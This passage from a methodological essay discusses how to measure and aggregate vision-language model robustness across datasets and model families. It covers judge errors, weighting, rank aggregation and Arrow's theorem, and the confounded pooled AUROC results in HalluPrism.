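A language model can also judge the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, Scale AI uses OpenAI's o3-mini in its automatic grading. A judge can recognise synonyms, but it also makes mistakes, which matter most if they are more common in some conditions than in others. Suppose a model answers 80% of items correctly both with and without blur, but its answers to blurred images are longer and vaguer. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers on clean images and 6% of those on blurred ones, measured accuracy falls from 78.4% to 75.2% entirely because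 of the grading.

To check for this, people should grade a random sample of answers from both the clean and perturbed runs, without knowing which run each answer came from. Wan and Wang's review of their most fragile failures was an efficient check on their main count, but it did not measure the judge's overall accuracy.

### A results table for one model

The table below gives the main results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The last two columns show the share of all items that changed from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. The 95% confidence margins are based on the paired results. They are not adjusted for the strongest upsampling having been selected as the worst of 133 conditions.

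| Dataset and condition | Accuracy | Drop | Newly wrong | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMBench**, clean | 88.4% | | | |
| No image | 40.2% | 48.2 (visual gain) | Not published | Not published |
| Mildest glass blur | 81.4% | 7.0 ± 2.0 | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Strongest elastic distortion | 62.6% | 25.8 ± 3.4 | 29.1% | 3.3% |
| Strongest upsampling | 62.1% | 26.3 ± 3.4 | 29.2% | 2.9% |
| **MMMU-Pro**, clean | 31.5% | | | |
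| No image | 24.4% | 7.1 (visual gain) | Not published | Not published |
| Mildest glass blur | 28.7% | 2.8 | Not published | Not published |
| Strongest elastic distortion | 24.1% | 7.4 | Not published | Not published |
| Strongest upsampling | 24.1% | 7.4 | Not published | Not published |

Without knowing how many answers changed in each direction on MMMU-Pro, a reader cannot calculate exact margins of error for those drops. With 324 items, the margin on a drop of 7.4 points would be 2.9 points if no answers changed from wrong to correct, and 4.5 points if 5% of all answers did.

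## How should scores from different datasets be combined?

Any average of scores over several datasets gives each dataset a weight, so whoever chooses the average also decides how much each weakness counts. Changing the weights can change which of two models ranks higher, unless one model is more robust on every dataset.

### Counting items or counting datasets

If Δ is a model's accuracy drop on dataset d, its average drop over D datasets is

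$$\bar{\Delta}=\sum_{d=1}^{D}w_d\,\Delta_d$$

where the weights w add up to 1. A micro-average counts every item equally, so a dataset with n of the suite's N items has a weight of n/N. A macro-average counts every dataset equally, so each weight is 1/D.

The table compares two invented models on HalluPrism's four datasets, using the datasets' real sizes.

| Dataset | Items | Weight in micro-average | Weight in macro-average | Model A's drop | Model B's drop |
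|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 9,000 | 61.6% | 25% | 2 | 7 |
| VizWiz-VQA | 4,319 | 29.6% | 25% | 12 | 8 |
| HallusionBench | 951 | 6.5% | 25% | 10 | 6 |
| VSR | 340 | 2.3% | 25% | 20 | 10 |
| **Micro-average** | | | | **5.9** | **7.3** |
| **Macro-average** | | | | **11.0** | **7.75** |

Model A is more robust by the micro-average and Model B by the macro-average. A has the smaller drop only on POPE, but POPE supplies 62% of the items. The micro-average therefore gives absent objects 26 times as much weight as spatial relations, although nobody decided that they matter that much more. POPE is this large partly because it comes in three versions. If the suite included only one version and the drops stayed the same, B would have the smaller micro-average drop, at 7.5 points to A's 8.6.

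The macro-average also depends on what the builder decides to count as a dataset. Listing POPE's three versions as separate datasets would shrink B's lead from 3.25 points to 0.5.

A macro-average is also usually less precise than a micro-average. Suppose that on every dataset 8% of answers change from correct to wrong and 3% change from wrong to correct. If all items are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.5 points for the micro-average and 1.1 points for the macro-average. Two thirds of the macro-average's variance comes from VSR, which has only 340 items.

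The micro-average estimates the drop on an item drawn at random from the combined files. This is useful if the mix of items resembles what users will ask, which is unlikely when each dataset's size is an arbitrary result of how it was built. The macro-average is the better default for a suite that covers several weaknesses.

Taking the same number of items from each dataset makes the two averages equal. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a suite for language models, cuts every test to 1,000 items. Equal samples in HalluPrism could have at most 340 items each, which would discard over 90% of the suite.

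### Averaging within groups first

When several datasets test the same ability, a builder can average them first and then average the groups. With G groups, and D<sub>g</sub> datasets in group g, the result is

$$\bar{\Delta}_{\mathrm{groups}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{D_g}\sum_{d\in g}\Delta_d$$

If POPE and HallusionBench form one hallucination group and each of the other two datasets forms its own group, Model A's average drop is 12.7 points and Model B's is 8.2.

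Grouping matters most when one source supplies many tests. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) combines 551 text-retrieval tasks from 35 benchmarks. One of these benchmarks has 13 datasets in 14 languages each, or 182 tasks. Tateno averages the languages within each dataset, then the 13 datasets, and counts the result as one benchmark among 35. This lowers that benchmark's weight to 2.9%, from the 33% it would have if every task counted equally.

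Tateno uses this average in the analysis, but the public leaderboard shows a plain average over tasks by default because that is easier to interpret when users filter the list. The paper calls the plain average a micro-average, although it weights tasks equally rather than queries, so readers may need to check what a published "micro-average" is averaged over.

Grouping datasets can also correct for material they share. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that two of the 19 tasks in VTAB, an image benchmark, use the same pictures, so a plain average gives those pictures extra weight.

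### Is a point on one dataset worth a point on another?

All these averages treat a ten-point drop as the same loss on every dataset. But guessing hides part of the loss on questions with few possible answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, so

$$k=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-c}{1-c},\qquad \Delta_k=\frac{\Delta}{1-c}$$

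If a model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, a ten-point drop in accuracy means that it can no longer work out the answer to 20% of the items in a yes-or-no dataset, 13% in one with four options, 11% in one with ten options, and 10% in one whose answers are almost impossible to guess.

This correction makes drops more comparable if the model guesses at random, but it also effectively changes the datasets' weights. In the invented example, it doubles the drops and their margins of error on POPE, HallusionBench and VSR, which have two possible answers, and leaves the drop on VizWiz-VQA unchanged if guessing never works there. The macro-averages become 19.0 for A and 13.5 for B.

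Real models rarely guess evenly among the answer options. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues' models did much better without images than random guessing would. Open answers can also be easy to guess. A model that replied "unanswerable" to every VizWiz-VQA question in HalluPrism would be right 32% of the time. If blur made a model give that reply more often, the model would gain points on the unanswerable questions and lose points on the others.

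Correcting for chance cannot put scores from different scoring rules on one scale. For example, the tests in *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) include both POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions, and MM-Vet, which uses GPT-4 to grade open-ended answers. The correction also does not account for difficulty, even though a model with low accuracy on clean inputs has less room for its score to fall. No formula can determine whether reporting a chair that is not in the image is as bad as misreading a medicine label.

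### Ranks and wins instead of points

Some researchers avoid the problem of different scales by combining the models' ranks on each dataset instead of their scores. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. System A has the best total score, mainly because of one task with scores from 10 to 15, while most of the others have scores below 3. But System C is best on three tasks and has the best total rank. Putting the tasks on a common scale would stop the large numbers from dominating, but Colombo and colleagues argue that it would not account for how hard each task is.

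The average rank of model i is the mean of its positions on the D datasets. Its pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons that it wins against the other m − 1 models:

$$\bar{r}_i=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}r_{id},\qquad W_i=\frac{1}{D(m-1)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[r_{id}<r_{jd}]$$

With m models and no ties, the win rate equals (m − average rank) / (m − 1), so win rate and average rank always put the models in the same order. The next table applies the methods to the clean accuracies that Prakash and colleagues measured in HalluPrism.

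| | LLaVA-Vicuna | LLaVA-Mistral | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| VizWiz-VQA | 53.9% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 54.0% |
| HallusionBench | 47.7% | 52.6% | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| VSR | 51.5% | 70.3% | 87.4% | 71.8% |
| **Micro-average** | 74.8% | 76.2% | 79.8% | 75.6% |
| **Macro-average** | 60.4% | 66.7% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| **Average rank** | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
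| **Pairwise win rate** | 8% | 58% | 92% | 42% |

Qwen3-VL comes first by every method, but second place varies. Gemma 4 is 3.5 points ahead of LLaVA-Mistral by macro-average, but behind it by micro-average and by rank. Gemma ranks only one place above LLaVA-Mistral on HallusionBench, despite leading by 15.6 points, and three places below it on POPE, where it trails by 2.2 points, because the other two models score in between.

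Ranking therefore makes a tiny difference in accuracy count as a whole place. Dehghani and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give models the same rank if their accuracies fall in the same one-point bin. This reduces the problem but creates arbitrary boundaries. If the bins start at whole numbers, LLaVA-Mistral's 89.1% and Qwen3-VL's 88.9% on POPE would still fall in different bins.

Colombo and colleagues also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. The ranking by mean scores was badly wrong after two to five reversals, while their best rank-based method withstood about ten. However, scores could be spread much more widely on the reversed tasks than on the rest, which puts the mean at a disadvantage. The simulation is good evidence that ranks help when a few tasks have both misleading results and large scores, but it is weaker evidence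 for a suite in which every dataset reports accuracy.

Different ways of combining ranks suit different purposes. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) adapts eight voting rules, with datasets as voters and models as candidates. The plurality rule counts only first places, so it favours models that excel on some datasets. The threshold rule favours the model that comes last least often, which suits a user who wants to avoid very poor results on any dataset. The Borda rule gives a model one point for each model it beats on each dataset, so it ranks models in the same order as their win rates.

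Rofin and colleagues applied five of the rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. On GLUE, every rule gave the same winner as the mean, but the human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher. On SuperGLUE, three of the five produced a different winner. The correlation between the full Borda ranking and the ranking by means was only 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE.

### Arrow's theorem

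Gemma and LLaVA-Mistral each beat the other on two datasets, so their average ranks would be equal if they were the only models. Adding either of the other models breaks the tie in LLaVA-Mistral's favour, even though the scores of the original two stay the same.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule based on rankings has some defect of this kind. Applied to datasets, his theorem concerns four requirements:

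1. The rule produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever order each dataset puts the models in.
2. If every dataset puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. No single dataset always determines the overall ranking.
4. The overall order of two models depends only on how each dataset orders those two.

With at least three models and at least two datasets, no rule for combining the datasets' rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy all four of Arrow's conditions: the rule works for any set of rankings, it places one model above another whenever every dataset does, no single dataset always determines the result, and the order of any two models depends only on how the datasets order those two. Average ranks and win rates violate the fourth condition, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

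Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much adding weaker models can change the ranking of the leading ones in 11 benchmarks that use win rates. They ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change that ranking most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model moved by half or more of the possible places. In seven of the 11 benchmarks, a move of two places is enough to reach that threshold, because there are only 26 models and the top fifth is about five.

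Arrow's theorem does not apply to micro- or macro-averages, because they use the size of each difference as well as its direction. Model A's average drop stays the same whichever other models are in the study, unless the researcher rescales the scores by the study's best and worst results. But averaging assumes that points on different datasets are comparable. A builder who rejects that assumption has to use ranks and accept one of their defects.

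### When majority voting works

Another option is to compare two models at a time and prefer the one that wins on more datasets. This satisfies the fourth requirement but can violate the first, because the results can form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such cycles in language-model results. They treated measures on a single dataset, such as accuracy, speed and answer length, as the voters, rather than treating each dataset as a voter. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

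Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues set out three conditions under which the rankings have enough structure for majority voting to satisfy the other requirements:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
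- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each voter puts one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which.
- **Nearly identical rankings.** No two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

The first two conditions also require an odd number of voters. HalluPrism's accuracies happen to be single-peaked, since with the models in the table's order, accuracy on each dataset rises to one peak and then falls. But there are four datasets, so ties are possible. Majority voting puts Qwen3-VL first, Gemma and LLaVA-Mistral equal second, and LLaVA-Vicuna last. The tie seems fair, because the other methods disagree about which of the two models ranks higher.

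Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 41% of combinations. This share was 99% when all the measures were versions of accuracy and 33% when they included speed or length. Because majority voting can work even when none of the conditions holds, it gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

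These results are encouraging, but most of the combinations had only three to five models, and the conditions held less often with more models. They held most often when the voters measured nearly the same thing, so they may hold less often for datasets chosen to expose different weaknesses. When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they recommend publishing a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it.

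### The more datasets disagree, the more weights matter

Ranking models by their average scores does not produce cycles, but the ranking can depend heavily on which datasets are included. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models by their mean scores on different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes.

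Zhang and Hardt tested how much an overall ranking could change when they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This leaves the expected order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the differences between their scores, so it works like lowering the task's weight. For seven benchmarks that use mean scores, they searched for the amounts of label noise that would change the overall ranking most. The more the order of the models differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96.

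Zhang and Hardt searched for the label changes that would most disrupt the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks rank models very differently. Even when at least half of each task's labels stayed intact, so that no task's weight could be more than twice another's, one of the 100 models moved by about 45% of the possible places. This was a worst case, so ordinary disagreements about weights would usually change the ranking less.

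Their result creates a dilemma for builders of robustness suites, who add datasets to reveal different weaknesses but get a less stable overall ranking the more the datasets differ. A stable ranking may only mean that the datasets test much the same things. Researchers can report how far the weights would have to change to alter the ranking, rather than look for an average that avoids this problem. In the invented example, Model A comes first only if POPE receives more than about 47% of the weight, with the other datasets' weights kept in the same proportions. A reader who would give absent objects less weight than that should prefer Model B.

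### Should a suite publish a single number?

Anyone choosing a model has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. A published average makes the weighting explicit, and readers can recompute the average from the drop on each dataset. If a suite's builders publish no average, model developers will calculate their own, perhaps with weights that favor their models. A single number also makes it easy to track whether new versions of a model are improving.

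However, an average lets a good result on one dataset compensate for a bad one on another. Model A's macro-average drop is 11.0 points, but it loses only 2 points on POPE and 20 on VSR. Someone choosing a model to guide a warehouse robot needs to know about the drop on VSR, while someone building an assistant for blind people will care more about VizWiz-VQA. Dehghani and colleagues also object that averages favour all-round models over specialists, although many users need a model for only one task.

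For a suite built for diagnosis, the second argument is stronger. HalluPrism combines four datasets to separate kinds of error, and an overall average would mix them together again. Such a suite should present the drop in score on each dataset as its main result. A single number is more useful when the builders can name the decision it will inform, such as choosing a general assistant, and can justify the weights for that decision. Even then, they should report the separate drops beside it.

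### What to decide before seeing the results

Researchers who choose how to average scores after seeing the results can often determine the conclusion. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed an earlier comparison of statistical methods, varying the datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing scores and the way of combining results. Depending on these choices, almost every method could look best or worst. The datasets and the performance measure mattered most, but the other two choices also had an effect.

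In HalluPrism, the way scores are summarized affects the conclusion. Prakash and colleagues tested whether extra instructions could correct risky answers. One approach gave every item the same general instruction to reason carefully, while the other chose an instruction to match the item's V, L and A scores. Four models and four datasets gave 16 comparisons.

| Summary | No extra instruction | General instruction | Matched instruction |
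|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with the highest accuracy | 6 | 3 | **7** |
| Average with every answer equal | **76.6%** | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Average with every comparison equal | **68.8%** | 66.9% | 68.7% |

Matched instructions do better on the count of wins, but leaving the models alone does better on both averages, though by only 0.1 points on one of them. Prakash and colleagues published the wins and the average over answers, so readers can see the conflict. A researcher who published only the count could have presented matched instructions as the best policy.

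Before running any models, a builder should name one primary outcome, such as the macro-average drop over a listed set of conditions. The builder should also fix the weights and groups in advance, and state whether the scores will be corrected for chance. Other summaries can still appear, labelled as secondary.

The plan also needs a rule for missing scores, because a model may fail to run on a dataset or its developer may leave one out. Averaging only the available scores favors models that are missing the hardest dataset. Without VSR, Model A's macro-average drop would shrink from 11.0 points to 8.0. Tateno ranks only models with complete results for the tasks on display. Another fair option is to compare models only on the datasets they share, which would give drops of 8.0 points for A and 7.0 for B. If the perturbation itself causes a model to fail, for example by enlarging an image beyond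 the model's input limit, the failure is part of the result and should count as wrong answers.

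## What can results pooled across model families show?

Most suites test several models and often combine their results in the headline figures. Researchers use these pooled figures to describe the models in the study, to estimate how much a perturbation usually lowers performance, or to train a program that predicts failures.

Describing pooled results requires very few assumptions. The four models that Prakash and colleagues tested answered 76.6% of HalluPrism's 14,610 questions correctly, and that figure describes only those models and questions. Estimating how a new model will perform requires more assumptions. Saxena and colleagues found that the strongest upsampling lowered accuracy on MMBench by about 31 points, averaged over nine models. Anyone who expects a similar drop in a new model assumes that it resembles those nine. A trained predictor requires the strongest assumptions, because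 the relationship between its inputs and failure has to hold in every dataset and for every model.

### What HalluPrism's 0.95 measures

Testing four models on HalluPrism's 14,610 items gives 58,440 records. Prakash and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the "failure family" of each record, such as object hallucination or spatial error. They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single category, AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random record from the category higher than a random record from outside it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They averaged the AUROCs across categories, weighting each category by its size.

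XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.78 with only the model's confidence in its answer as input. It reached 0.95 when it instead used V (sensitivity to a degraded image), L (confidence kept with a blank image) and A (unstable grounding), and 0.97 with all four inputs.

The 0.95 measures how well V, L and A identify the type of question. Despite the label's name, these figures are not about failures. The paper's main text puts correct answers in a "no failure" category, but according to a table caption in the appendix, the pooled experiment used the label supplied with each benchmark item. Every POPE record therefore counts as "object hallucination", whatever the model answered. Across the whole object hallucination category, 86.5% of the 38,364 records are correct answers.

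The type of question depends heavily on the dataset. POPE and VSR each have only one type label, so the dataset name determines the label for 64% of the records. VizWiz-VQA and HallusionBench have two each. A classifier given only the dataset name reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than the classifier given V, L and A.

V, L and A can also reveal which dataset an example comes from. For LLaVA-Mistral, A averaged 0.06 on POPE, 0.10 on VSR, 0.24 on HallusionBench and 0.48 on VizWiz-VQA. As with V, the free-form answers in VizWiz-VQA probably account for part of its high A. A also accounted for half of the total feature importance in the pooled XGBoost classifier, more than any other input.

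### How pooling creates a high score

A small invented example shows how this works when the target really is failure. Suppose a model fails on 90 of 100 records in one dataset and 10 of 100 in another. A useless score gives every record in the first dataset a 1 and every record in the second a 0. If we draw one failure and one success at random, the failure has the higher score with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and the two tie with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9. The pooled AUROC is

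$$0.9\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9)=0.90$$

Within each dataset all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.50. The score has learned which dataset is harder and nothing else.

HalluPrism shows the same effect when it uses confidence to predict whether an answer is correct. For Gemma 4, the AUROC was between 0.690 and 0.779 on the four separate datasets, but 0.809 on the pooled data. Both LLaVA models also scored higher on the pooled data than on any single dataset.

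Pooling the models instead lowered the AUROC. Each model's own AUROC over all four datasets was between 0.809 and 0.836, but the AUROC for all four models together was 0.783, probably because a confidence of 0.9 does not mean the same thing for every model. A pooled AUROC can therefore overstate or understate how well a score works for one model on one dataset.

### What is left within each dataset

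Prakash and colleagues recognised that dataset and failure type overlap, and ran several controls. When the classifier was given the dataset, the model and the confidence, adding V, L and A raised AUROC only from 0.986 to 0.991, but raised Macro-F1 from 0.705 to 0.782. A category's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records assigned to the category that belong there) and recall (the share of the category's records that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The gain in Macro-F1 must come from HallusionBench and VizWiz-VQA, because the dataset alone determines the label in the other two.

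They also ran this control with a label that does depend on correctness. Adding V, L and A then raised AUROC by 0.006 and Macro-F1 by 0.040. With the dataset and model known, confidence alone did slightly better than V, L and A, at 0.847 against 0.838.

The most informative control trains and tests within one dataset at a time. The classifier also knows which model gave each answer.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Confidence | V, L and A | All four |
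|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Attribute question or object question | 0.634 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| VizWiz-VQA | Unanswerable or answerable question | 0.707 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| POPE | Wrong or correct answer | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| VSR | Wrong or correct answer | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.735 |

V, L and A carry information that confidence lacks, and the dataset's identity cannot explain it. But the two large gains are in recognising types of question. When the classifier had to predict errors, V, L and A beat confidence by 0.016 on POPE and by 0.002 on VSR, where the difference could easily be chance with 340 items. On POPE, V, L and A are more useful as a supplement to confidence than as a replacement, since all four inputs together reach 0.860.

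Another control removed VSR, the only dataset with the relation swap. This control used logistic regression, a simpler classifier. V, L and A raised AUROC from 0.761 to 0.839 without VSR, almost the same gain as with it (0.752 to 0.828), so the relation swap is not the source of the pooled result. However, VSR supplies only 2% of the records, and the three remaining datasets still have different labels, so this control does not address the confounding.

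Prakash and colleagues also point out that the gain in Macro-F1 was larger without VSR. Most of the difference arises because removing VSR removes the spatial category, so the score is averaged over four categories instead of five. If the classifier had an F1 near zero on spatial items, dropping them would multiply both scores by about 5/4, from 0.260 and 0.333 to 0.325 and 0.416. The published scores without VSR are 0.329 and 0.422.

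### Testing on a new model or a new dataset

Researchers can test whether a predictor works for a new model by training it on data from all the other models. In HalluPrism's leave-one-model-out test, Macro-F1 rose from 0.558 to 0.716. Guessing the most common label in each dataset would score exactly 0.558, so the improvement suggests that V, L and A help to identify question types for a new model too. But the predictor had already trained on other models' answers to the same items, and its target was again the item's label.

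A stricter test would hold out the items as well. Wan and Wang did this when they used three models' failures to choose which tests to run on a fourth. Their predictor was not trained on the fourth model's answers or the images, and it was built to predict real failures. Its success is therefore better evidence that something about failures carries over between models.

Detecting failures is even harder on a dataset left out of training. Prakash and colleagues trained a failure-detection classifier on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the published AUROCs, with one minus each value in brackets.

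| Dataset left out | Confidence | V, L and A | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 0.339 (0.661) | 0.492 (0.508) | 0.371 (0.629) |
| POPE | 0.201 (0.799) | 0.375 (0.625) | 0.229 (0.771) |
| VSR | 0.290 (0.710) | 0.416 (0.584) | 0.274 (0.726) |
| VizWiz-VQA | 0.300 (0.700) | 0.328 (0.672) | 0.331 (0.669) |

All twelve published values are below 0.5, so the classifier seems to do worse than guessing. Prakash and colleagues attribute the weak results to differences between the datasets. Those differences cannot easily explain the confidence column, since low confidence went with wrong answers in every dataset. A reversed label is more likely. The values in brackets are close to those for confidence within each dataset, such as 0.779 to 0.835 for the four models on POPE.

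If the label was reversed, confidence detects failures about as well on a new dataset as on one in the training data. V, L and A do worse, and adding them to confidence helps only on VSR. If the label was not reversed, none of these inputs transfers to a new dataset. In either case, the results do not support using V, L and A to detect failures on new datasets.

### Four answers to one item are not four items

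HalluPrism also contains less evidence than 58,440 independent records would. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the others, so four answers to it provide less information than four answers to different questions. Questions that share a photograph have the same effect. With m models and an average correlation of r between their results, the variance of the pooled average is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as with independent records. The paper does not report the correlation, but if it were 0.5, the factor for four models would be 2.5, and the 58,440 records would carry as much information as about 23,400 independent ones. Each additional model would add less information than the last, and at this correlation no number of models could provide more than 29,220 independent records would.

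The same correlation helps when comparing two models. If the same items are hard for both, the difficulty of the sample largely cancels out of the difference between their scores. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of that difference is half what it would be if their results were independent.

Shared items can also make a predictor look better than it is. Prakash and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into five folds and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the other four. If a program assigns records to folds individually, then for 99% of the test records, the training set includes at least one other model's answer to the same item. In the pooled experiment, all four answers to an item also have the same label. The benefit may be small, because a classifier with only four numbers as input cannot simply look up the item, but keeping each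 item's records in one fold would remove the doubt.

When calculating a margin of error, researchers should likewise keep all the models' answers to an item together. Wan and Wang did this by resampling whole images, and they used the same draws to calculate intervals for the differences between models. Resampling images shows how much a result might change with other images, but not with other models.

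### Averages over models and over families

Models from one developer often share training data and components, so several sizes of the same model are not independent evidence about models in general. Saxena and colleagues report averages over nine models, of which three are Qwen, three InternVL, two Molmo and one Gemma, so Qwen and InternVL each have a third of the weight and Gemma has a ninth. The next table shows how many points accuracy on MMBench drops under each of five changes at its strongest setting. Shot noise imitates the grain in photographs taken in poor light.

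| Change | Qwen | InternVL | Molmo | Gemma | Mean of nine models | Mean of four families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 | 30.7 | 31.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Downsampling | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.5 |

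Upsampling and elastic distortion do similar damage to every model family. Shot noise hurts InternVL and Gemma more than twice as much as Qwen and Molmo, so the average drop of 8.5 points is not representative of any of the four.

Weighting the families equally changes these averages by half a point at most, partly because the study happens to include three Qwen models, which usually lose little, and three InternVL models, which usually lose a lot. With six Qwen models and one from each other family, the average drop for shot noise would have been 6.8 points instead of 8.5.

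The choice of weighting matters more for the severe-failure rate on MMMU-Pro, which is the share of conditions under which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. This rate averages 11.1% over the nine models but 13.2% over the four families. The difference comes from Gemma, which had a rate of 27.1%, while no other model exceeded 16.5%. Equal weighting stops large families from dominating, but here it also gives one model a quarter of the total weight. Researchers should publish the figure for each family so that readers can see when this happens.

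### Can four families predict a fifth?

If the four families were a random sample from a normally distributed population, their average drop and standard deviation s would give a 95% prediction interval for a new family:

$$\bar{\Delta}\pm 3.18\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{4}}$$

The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because four values give only a rough estimate of the spread. For the strongest upsampling, the interval runs from about 24 to 39 points, so a new family would very probably lose a lot. For shot noise, it runs from −6 to 24 points, so a new family could lose a lot or even gain slightly. The number of items in the suite hardly affects the width of these intervals.

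Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Researchers choose popular model families with downloadable weights that fit on their hardware, rather than sampling at random from all possible models, and those families may use similar image encoders or training data. It is reasonable to expect the upsampling result to hold for similar models, but the shot noise result is best reported as four separate findings.

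### What counts as a family?

Prakash and colleagues count their four models as four families, although two are versions of LLaVA with different language models. Treating the two as one family would raise average accuracy on HallusionBench from 60.7% to 64.3%, because both LLaVA models did poorly there.

Whether to treat related models as one family depends on what the study measures. Two models with the same image encoder and different language models might react alike to blur but differently to a reworded question. In HalluPrism, the LLaVA models had nearly equal accuracy on POPE (89.1% and 88.6%) but scored 70.3% and 51.5% on VSR, which tests spatial relations. When the image was replaced with a blank one, the weaker model kept the same answer on 96.5% of VSR items and the other on 50.6%, so they hardly behave like one family on spatial questions. A researcher can run the analysis with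 the models grouped and again with them separate, and report whether the conclusion changes.

A count of wins can also depend on a single model. Prakash and colleagues report that instructions matched to an item's V, L and A scores gave higher accuracy than one general instruction in 10 of 16 comparisons. The matched instructions won all four comparisons on LLaVA-Mistral, but won two and lost two on each of the other models. Results also varied by dataset, from four wins out of four on HallusionBench to one out of four on POPE. The total therefore gives little reason to expect matched instructions to have an advantage on another model.

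### Comparing models on the same correct answers

Differences between models can also come from the questions each one gets right. A weak model may answer only easy questions correctly, and those answers may be harder to disturb. Wan and Wang therefore compared their four models on the 469 questions that all of them answered correctly with clean inputs. The table shows how often the answers stayed correct.

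| Model | Clean accuracy on all 1,500 questions | Still correct, image changed | Still correct, question changed | Still correct, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 97.75% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 99.78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 99.38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 99.75% |

The last column is higher because it includes only combinations where all four models passed the clean test and each of the two changes alone. This leaves 141,396 of the 187,600 possible combinations for each model.

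Matching reverses the ranking of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. When both inputs changed, Qwen2.5-VL was slightly more accurate over all 1,500 questions, at 67.3% against 66.6%. On the matched combinations, however, it failed more often than LLaVA-1.5, by 0.40 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.61). LLaVA-1.5 is therefore better at keeping the correct answers that the models share, although Qwen2.5-VL can answer more of the questions.

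Averaging over models can also hide a pattern in the results on the matched questions. For LLaVA-1.5, changes to the question caused more failures than changes to the image, by 1.1 points. For Qwen2.5-VL, changes to the image caused more, by 1.9 points. The average difference over all four models is only 0.2 points, although the two kinds of change were about equally harmful only for Qwen3-VL. Grouping by family would not have helped much, since the two Qwen models differ from each other.

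The matched set leaves out 1,031 of the 1,500 questions, mostly because BLIP-2 answered only about 620 correctly. Qwen3-VL answered about 1,134 correctly, but the matched set excludes 665 of those, so the comparison provides little evidence of how that model handles harder questions. Repeating the comparison without BLIP-2 would show whether the ranking of the other three models holds on a larger, harder set.

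### Do findings from small models carry over to frontier models?

Almost all of this evidence comes from fairly small models with public weights. The models in Wan and Wang's study have 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and those in Saxena and colleagues' study have 4 to 30 billion. The largest commercial models may differ from these in how they process images as well as in ability.

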